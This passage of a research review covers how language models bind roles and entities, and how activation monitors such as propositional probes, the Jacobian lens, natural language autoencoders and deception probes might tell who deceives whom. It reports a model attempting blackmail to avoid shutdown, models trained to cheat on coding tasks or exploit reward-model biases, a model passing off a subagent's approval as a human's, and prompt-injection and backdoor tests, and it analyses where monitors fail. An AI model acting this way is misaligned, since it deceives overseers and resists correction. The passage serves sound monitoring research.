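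Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these experiments on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. With 20 groups, the positional signal dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the positional signal indicated, which suggests that the signal was still present but blurred. The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper. The model relied mostly on the lexical signal when the answer was the last item in its group and on the reflexive signal when it was the first.

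The researchers combined the three signals in one formula. If they point to groups p, l and r, the score of group i is

score(i) = w₁ · bell curve centred on p + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The width of the bell curve depends on p, and the weights w₂ and w₃ depend on l and r. The researchers fitted these values to Gemma-2-2B's output for all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, setting some aside for testing. The formula's predictions agreed with the model's output by 95%.

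The 95% figure measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of answers that the formula predicts. Giving all 20 groups the same probability scores 50%. A formula that gives all the probability to the positional group scores only 44%, because that group is often the wrong one. The probabilities behind the 95% are also averaged over 150 edits for each combination, which hides differences between individual prompts.

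When Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text with filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied more on position. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

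### Slots for the current and previous entity

So far, each token has belonged to one group. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single token can also carry information about another. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each of which implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery. They then trained a set of linear probes on the activations at full stops to predict the traits of all the characters described up to that point. Different probes could learn to predict different characters' traits, so one might predict the current character's trait and another an earlier character's.

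Two clear slots emerged, one for the current character's trait and one for the previous character's. A single probe used for all cases was 30% accurate. Using two probes raised accuracy to 47%, and using four raised it to 56%; guessing would give about 7%. The weights of the two main probes were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" correspond to different directions.

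These two directions look like the echo features of the previous section, but a rotation doesn't seem to connect them. A rotation would preserve the similarities between traits, but the patterns of similarity in the two slots had a correlation of only 0.34. The evidence is indirect, because Bogdan and Lindsey compared the weights of probes, not the features. A search for echoes between these slots should still allow for matrices more general than rotations.

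The model used the two slots for different purposes. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", changing the information about Alice at Bob's tokens affected the model's answer when asked who came after Alice. Steering the previous-entity slot could also make the model answer that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But changing Alice's trait at Bob's tokens had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall, or who was tall. For those questions, the model used the trait information at Alice's own tokens, although a probe could also read the trait from Bob's.

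A single token may have to hold two bindings. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" is bound to two people and two verbs. If labels for all four were added to its activation, the sum wouldn't show who prepares the food and who consumes it, which is the original binding problem. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on questions about such sentences, and several much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model that always recovered one of the two bindings and guessed the other would score 75%.

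Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, usually succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possible explanations. These models might have a combined vector for each pair, such as "Alice prepares", which would be similar to a tensor product. They might instead keep each pair in a separate slot, or put the two bindings on neighbouring tokens. Outsiders can't check this directly because the models' activations aren't public.

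### Labels without meanings

Labelling features from the examples that activate them most strongly works badly for binding IDs. A feature for "second pair" could be active at "Bob" and "Thailand" in one text and at "stone" and "Box M" in another, and these examples share no topic. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that such vectors encode information by reference rather than by value, so a search for meaningful features could miss important relations.

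Researchers found binding IDs by comparing prompts in which the pairing or the order changed, and then testing whether the resulting vectors changed the answers. The same method could reveal binding labels among SAE features, including ones that an automatic labeller had discarded as meaningless.

The two slots create a different problem because their features have meanings but may describe a character other than the current one. If a text describes a deceptive character and then an honest one, a feature for "the previous character is deceptive" would be active throughout the description of the honest character. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that methods that label features from the immediate context could mislabel such features. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, no slot belonged permanently to either speaker, so an overseer cannot look for one slot for the user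 and another for the assistant. The slots tracked whether a character was current or earlier and, in some cases, whether the same speaker had described it.

### Information that takes two tokens to read

Even a correct reading of one token may be incomplete. If the activation at "user" includes the label for the first pair, a monitor still has to find the other token with that label to identify the deceiver. A linear probe on one token can't do this, because matching labels requires a comparison of two tokens, such as

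match(i, j) = ⟨P hᵢ, Q hⱼ⟩

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations, and the matrices P and Q extract the labels and put them in a common form. This is essentially what an attention head does with queries and keys. The next section describes propositional probes, which apply the idea to monitoring.

Prakash and colleagues found a clear case of information that depends on two places in the text. In some of their stories, a sentence stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. They took activations from a story where the character could see and copied them into a story where the character couldn't, then checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying the activations of that sentence alone worked in layers 10–23, and copying those of the question and answer alone worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they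 made both edits. This is probably because one edit changed the address and the other changed the pointer, and the two have to match.

A binding may also be hard to read until the model has to use it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes texts in which two objects each have one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one object, probes read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, and the difference vanished within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model goes back to the source when it gets a question instead of keeping the binding in a lasting slot. So if a monitor finds no binding at a late token, the model may still have the information.

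### Full stops as summaries

Other evidence suggests that a single token can hold a lot of information about the text before it. As described earlier, McCoy and colleagues could often reconstruct a whole sentence from the activation at its full stop. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that, in three model families, the preceding text was hardest to reconstruct from nouns and easiest from punctuation and words such as "the". Perhaps these tokens have room for a summary because they have little content of their own.

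To test whether models use punctuation tokens, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set activations to zero. In the later layers of GPT-2, the model could still answer questions when little remained except the full stops and question marks, and it did very badly without them. But by those layers the question mark's activation may already have contained the necessary facts from other words, so the result doesn't show that the full stops held them. The pattern was also weaker in newer models. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers, but not necessary in any of those three.

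The two formats may therefore serve different purposes. Labels on separate tokens suit questions about a particular fact, since the model can go back to the exact word. A summary on one token suits comparisons between neighbouring sentences, or text that depends on the general content of what came before. Bogdan and Lindsey's results fit this division, because their model used the copied information for comparisons but not for looking up individual traits. However, they edited all the tokens of a short sentence at once, so the model could have looked up the trait from either the word "tall" or the full stop after it. Editing the word and the full stop separately, for both kinds of question, would be a better test.

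Feng and Steinhardt found an exception, a multiple-choice task in which the model doesn't use binding IDs to match options to letters. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They copied the activations at the last token of "Negative" and the space after it from a prompt with the letters reversed, which was almost enough to reverse the answers. Those two tokens apparently held both the option and its letter, so the model didn't need a shared label to connect them. The task may favour this format, but the experiment also used a different model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task.

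The format may also change while a model works on a problem. Bogdan and Lindsey note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, often split "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" into two sentences. Each binding then has its own tokens, and the model no longer has to recover both from a single word.

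## What activation monitors can tell about who does what

A monitor can use the binding labels described in the previous section only if it compares tokens. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a monitor in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their propositional probes find the concepts in a text's activations, use the labels to match them up, and return statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

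### Propositional probes

The test texts describe two people by country, occupation and favourite food. The model is Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Each kind of concept has its own linear probe, which runs on the activation at every token. The country probe has a vector for each of 16 countries, equal to the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. It returns the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the activation, or nothing if no inner product exceeds a threshold.

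To match countries with people, the method also needs the directions that carry the labels. Feng and colleagues took texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and erased the labels by moving them to their midpoint. They then added a vector x to activations at the names and a vector y to activations at the countries, and measured how likely the model was to answer correctly. Only an x and a y that work as matching labels should bring the correct answers back. The effect therefore shows up in the second derivatives with respect to x and y together, and a matrix decomposition of these derivatives gave the 50 most important directions out of 5,120. The similarity of two tokens is then

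similarity(i, j) = hᵢᵀ U S² Uᵀ hⱼ

where the columns of U are the 50 directions and S contains their strengths. This is the matching formula of the previous section with P = Q. For every country, occupation and food, the method picks the name with the highest similarity.

The table compares the probes with the answers the model gives when asked. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of statements that appear in both the predicted and true lists divided by the number of distinct statements in the two lists combined.

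| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories, prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A readout that found every concept but assigned them all to one person would get three of the six statements right and score 3/9, or 0.33. The probes also scored 0.33 on the simple sentences when random directions replaced the 50 binding directions, so the binding directions account for the rest of the probes' original score on those sentences.

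The prompt injection was the sentence "Always answer the opposite." It changed many of the model's answers but hardly affected the probes, which suggests that the model still represented the facts correctly. This is a mild attack, since it tells the model how to answer without disputing the facts. For the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. The probes' score fell from 0.78 to 0.68, so the fine-tuning changed the activations somewhat.

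The probes got all six statements right for only 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones. Much of this error comes from missed concepts. In Spanish, the four concept probes found the complete set of names in 92% of texts, foods in 58%, countries in 88% and occupations in 74%. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed on 35% of texts, before counting any mistakes in pairing the concepts.

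In a third test, the text stated the genders of two people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes were much less biased than the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects how the model binds the facts as well as how it answers. When Dai and colleagues repeated the test with their grid of order-based cells, accuracy on texts that contradicted the stereotype improved further.

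The method works less well beyond these short, fixed descriptions. With three people, the similarity measure barely separates the second from the third. Facts that change are also difficult. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on texts about seven boxes whose contents change, and found that the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-70B doesn't hold the contents of all the boxes.

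Propositional probes also never have to identify a role, because the kind of concept determines the relation. "Peru", for example, can only be where someone lives. In "the model deceives the user", either party could fill either role, and the formula gives the same similarity for (model, user) as for (user, model). If an auditor also deceives a developer, the labels might show that the model belongs with the user and the auditor with the developer, but not who deceived whom in each pair. The simple sum of tensor products, by contrast, identifies both deceivers but not whom each one deceived. This comparison is an inference, but Feng and colleagues do leave the binding of fillers to roles for future work.

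### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turn an activation into a ranked list of words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated the matrix

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

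over 1,000 texts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ from t onwards. J converts a change in the activation at layer ℓ into the average resulting change in the final layer. The model's own output matrix W then turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the vector. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction in activation space with a word attached. Averaging over many texts separates what an activation disposes the model to say in general from what it is about to say in one particular text.

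The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation that lies in J-space never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-space part of each concept's vector held 6–7% of its variance. Replacing that part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced instead.

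The paper compares J-space to a neuroscience theory's "global workspace", a small store of information that many brain processes can use. The comparison is about function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

### What the lens found in audits

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". To check whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180.

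The lens also worked on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its lens readout at the start of the response included "secretly", "trick" and "fraud", which almost never appeared for a normal model. Another had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the reward models used for training, and its readout included "reward" and "bias" even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23.

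Words like "fake" and "fraud" in the lens output show that something is worth investigating, but not always who is responsible. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" because the model had recognised an attempt to deceive it. "Fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 was itself being deceptive, having a subagent approve an action and then passing the approval off as a human's.

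Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are bound together. They think the model may well organise its workspace in ways that such a list can't show, and they call the flat collection of concepts a useful first approximation.

The position where a word appears in the lens is a clue to who is acting, but an unreliable one. In the model that cheated on coding tasks, the deception words were strongest when the researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. However, when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "WARNING" at the user's words, although these were the assistant's reactions. "Fake" at a user's words might therefore describe the user's message or the reply the model is planning.

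### A direct test of roles in J-space

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether J-space contains roles, using the same two sentences about a model and a user as their motivation. Their experiments used sets of four sentences like these:

| Doctor's role | Doctor first | Doctor second |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
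| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

"Patient" here means the one the action affects. Both roles occur in both positions, so a readout can't succeed by word order alone. The main experiments used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions, totaling 2,400 sentences per model. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

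The researchers split each activation into its J-space part, made from up to 16 lens directions, and the remainder. They then trained linear probes on each part to predict whether a given noun was the agent. As a control, they also trained probes on a random subspace with 16 dimensions. The table shows the accuracy at the last token of the sentence, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
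|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The activation contains the roles, but the part that the lens selects, J-space, contains less role information than 16 random directions. This remained true with nonlinear probes and different training settings. However, the gap between J-space and the random subspace is small in the two Gemma models, and the J-space scores are a little above chance.

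The high accuracy of the remainder is less informative, because the full activation has thousands of dimensions and removing any 16 directions would probably leave most of the role information in place. The comparison with the random subspace is better evidence that J-space has no special share of that information.

### Probes that fail on new nouns

The probes above were trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at the last token was 0.283 for the full activation, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for J-space. All three are well below chance, so the probes usually gave the reversed answer.

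A tensor product code would make transfer of this kind unreliable. The following derivation is an inference and does not come from the paper. Let f₁ and f₂ be the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse". Apart from the verb, the two ways of assigning the roles give

f₁ ⊗ agent + f₂ ⊗ patient and f₂ ⊗ agent + f₁ ⊗ patient

and the difference between them is

(f₁ − f₂) ⊗ (agent − patient)

A probe trained on this pair should learn roughly this direction. For "teacher" and "student", with vectors g₁ and g₂, the difference is (g₁ − g₂) ⊗ (agent − patient). The inner product of the two differences is

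⟨f₁ − f₂, g₁ − g₂⟩ · |agent − patient|²

The second factor is always positive, so transfer depends only on how the differences between the nouns align. The probe performs at chance if these differences are perpendicular and reverses the roles if they point in opposite directions. All three pairs can fail at once, as with the three arrows on the clock face in the first section, where any two arrows add up to one that points directly away from the third.

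The same algebra predicts better transfer at the noun's own token, if that token mainly encodes its own noun and role. The difference between roles is then f₁ ⊗ (agent − patient), and transfer depends on ⟨f₁, g₁⟩. This inner product is probably positive, because "doctor" and "teacher" both describe people. At the end of the sentence, by contrast, what the two nouns share cancels out in f₁ − f₂. In the experiment, probes on the full activation at the noun's token transferred with accuracies of 0.59 to 0.64, while accuracy in J-space stayed at 0.51 to 0.52.

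Those accuracies are better than they look, because a probe at "doctor" can reach at most 75% on the active and passive sentences. The models read from left to right, so the activation at "doctor" is the same for "The doctor treated" and "The doctor was treated". The probe therefore has to guess when "doctor" comes before the verb, as it does in half of those sentences.

Dawlah and colleagues explain the reversed answers differently. Since every source fell below chance at the last token, they attribute the reversal to the setup of the probing experiment, not to J-space. J-space accuracy was 0.320 in all three models, which supports their explanation because it would be a strange coincidence if the noun vectors of three different models were misaligned to the same degree. Measuring ⟨f₁ − f₂, g₁ − g₂⟩ for many pairs and checking whether it predicts which pairs transfer would help decide between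 the two explanations.

An accuracy of 0.98 on familiar nouns doesn't show that a probe has found a general direction for "agent". A monitor trained on sentences about "the model" and "the user" would also need testing on sentences about "the assistant" and "the administrator".

### Steering the answer without changing the roles

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to steer the models. For each noun, they estimated the direction in activation space that would make the model more likely to name that noun when asked "Who treated someone?" In Gemma-3-12B, adding this direction raised the log-odds of the noun by 0.94 and subtracting it lowered them by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect. Steering also worked in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in Qwen.

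Such a push might only make the model more likely to say "doctor", so the researchers measured whether it changed the gap between sentences in which the doctor acts and sentences in which the doctor is acted on. In all three models, the push changed the gap no more than control pushes did, such as one towards a noun that wasn't in the sentence. At the strongest setting in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.18 for the real push and −0.22 for the control.

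This negative result is weak, partly because of how the score works. In the paper's example with the doctor and the lawyer, the average log-odds of "doctor" are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. Suppose a push really does move the doctor towards the role of agent, and this adds 0.94 to both numbers. They become 9.50 and −0.75, and the gap is still 10.25. With an additive code and a linear readout, a push of fixed size would always leave the gap unchanged, even if it changed the role representation. The score can detect a role change only if the model responds differently in the two kinds of sentence. (This objection is again an inference.)

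A check on the strength of the edits also failed. The researchers swapped the lens components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other noun. They required that noun's probability to rise by at least 0.05, but it changed by at most 0.0048. They accept that the steering directions might be irrelevant to binding or that the edits might have been too weak.

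The second possibility is plausible because they edited only one token at one layer. Gurnee and colleagues made their successful exchanges at every token, and McCoy and colleagues found that changing a role at one token often failed when changing it at several worked. Dawlah and colleagues suggest copying in the activation from the sentence with reversed roles, which would show how large an effect an edit at that token and layer can have.

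### Removing the lens directions

The last experiment removed the ten strongest lens directions from one token's activation. The researchers measured how much the model's preference for the right answer to role questions shrank, as a share of its original size. From this they subtracted the same measure for questions about which person fits a professional description. The result, the binding deficit, should be zero if the removal harms both kinds of question equally. At the noun's token, they found the following:

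| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding deficit | Deficit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79% | 77% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 74% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99% | 74% | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Removing the directions at the last token had no effect in any model. Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on the comparison questions also fell, and the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult to begin with, so the deficit is hard to interpret. But it is almost as large as the deficit in the 27B model, so the two models may be more alike than you would expect from counting only one as positive.

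The positive result held with two other lenses. One was the R-lens, which Blank, Bhatia and Nanda introduced in 2026 to reduce the errors that accumulate when calculating derivatives back to early layers. The other was a J-lens fitted to the same texts as the R-lens. Gemma-3-27B-IT was both the largest Gemma model and the only one fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

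The damage need not conflict with the probes, which found little role information in J-space, because a direction can be necessary for answering a question about roles without encoding the role. For instance, the model might use information outside J-space to find the agent's token and then need the J-space part to retrieve the agent's name. The comparison questions make this explanation less likely, since they also require naming one of the two people, but the model may answer them differently.

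Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on these directions would miss role assignments that the model represents. The probe results support this conclusion for simple sentences about agents and patients. The steering results add little evidence, and the removal experiment does not settle whether J-space plays some part in binding in the Gemma models.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

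Unlike a list of words, a sentence can state who deceives whom. Gurnee and colleagues note that tools that describe activations in free text can express such relations, but take more compute to run and may produce details with no basis in the activation. They see the J-lens as a complement to these tools.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It has two parts, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads the description and tries to recover the activation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, both first learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. After that, reinforcement learning trains them together with the reward

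reward = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

where ĥ is the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction gets 0 and a perpendicular one gets −2.

This reward may provide little incentive to get roles right. Suppose the part of an activation that encodes who deceives whom accounts for 1% of its squared length, and a description with the roles reversed produces a reconstruction that is perfect except that this part has the opposite sign. The cosine between the activation and its reconstruction is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the reward falls only from 0 to −0.04. A description of the wrong topic would lower the reward far more. The 1% is invented, and the calculation is an inference from the formula.

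The closest existing test is consistent with this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The correct description matched better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it matched better than versions with one false claim added only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hardly distinguishable from chance. Paraphrasing a description made little difference, so the two parts of the NLA don't seem to rely on a private code.

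The false claims in that test introduced content absent from the conversation. A claim that reversed who did what would, if anything, be harder to detect, because it would contain the same concepts as the conversation. Denamganaï proposes adding a training term that rewards descriptions for ruling out close alternatives. Sentences with reversed roles would be natural alternatives to include.

NLAs do well at a different kind of composition, adding and subtracting activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalisers for four models sums such as king − man + woman. When the activations came from each word's own token, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word (here "queen"), and very few mentioned the subtracted word. This shows that verbalisers can handle sums of activations they never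 saw in training. The experiment doesn't test whether they can tell who does what, because a sum is the same in any order.

Activation oracles, the other main tool of this kind, are copies of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. An overseer could ask an oracle directly who is deceiving whom, but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles are often vague and sometimes invent things. The paper's changes to the training made oracles more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies another weakness, which is that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

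The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results in case the oracle favoured the last option. A question about whether the model is deceiving the user or the user is deceiving the model would need the same precaution.

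### Reading the text or reading the model

Even a correct answer may not come from the model's own representation of roles. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the text inversion objection, that a tool can learn to reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then describe that text. Such a tool would get the roles right if the text says "the user plans to deceive the model", but it would not reveal a plan that the model never wrote down.

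Some evidence suggests that NLAs can also reveal information that isn't stated in the text. The same paper applied verbalisers to 12 models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions included the word at 14–27% of token positions. The verbalisers can't have copied the word, but they might have inferred it from the hints.

No one seems to have published tests of NLAs or activation oracles on sentences with reversed roles. Dawlah and colleagues suggest running an NLA on Gemma-3-27B-IT, which would allow a direct comparison with their lens results. A useful version of the test would include sentences that state the roles, as well as conversations in which a model has a reason to deceive but doesn't mention it.

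### Training a probe to find the deceiver

A linear probe for deception takes less compute than any of these text tools, but how researchers choose its training examples may determine whether it detects a deceitful model or only the topic of deception. The following sketch is an inference from the additive picture of activations. Let D be a vector that is present whenever deception is involved. Let R be a vector perpendicular to D that the network adds when the model is the deceiver and subtracts when the model is deceived.

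If the training data contrasts deceitful answers with honest ones, the probe learns roughly D + R. Suppose D has length 2 and R has length 1. Then the scores are as follows:

| Situation | Activation | Probe D + R | Probe R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | D + R | 5 | 1 |
| The user deceives the model | D − R | 3 | −1 |
| A story about two other people | D | 4 | 0 |
| No deception | 0 | 0 | 0 |

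A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the deceitful and honest training examples, would flag the first three situations. If training instead contrasts the first two situations, D drops out and R remains, which separates the deceitful model from everything else. The truth probes in the section on negation failed for a similar reason. Their training data didn't separate truth from association.

How serious this is depends on the relative size of D and R in real models. Gurnee and colleagues cite a related finding that suggests D could be large. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. If models represent deception in the same way, a probe trained without examples that reverse the roles will mostly learn to detect the topic of deception.

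Adding reversed roles to the training data may still not be enough, because R could differ between pairs of parties, as the probes that failed on new nouns show. Researchers would therefore have to hold some parties, such as "the administrator", out of the training data and check that the probe still identifies the deceiver when they appear. They should also include truthful answers about deception, such as an explanation of how a common fraud works, since a model that gives one is neither deceiving anyone nor being deceived.
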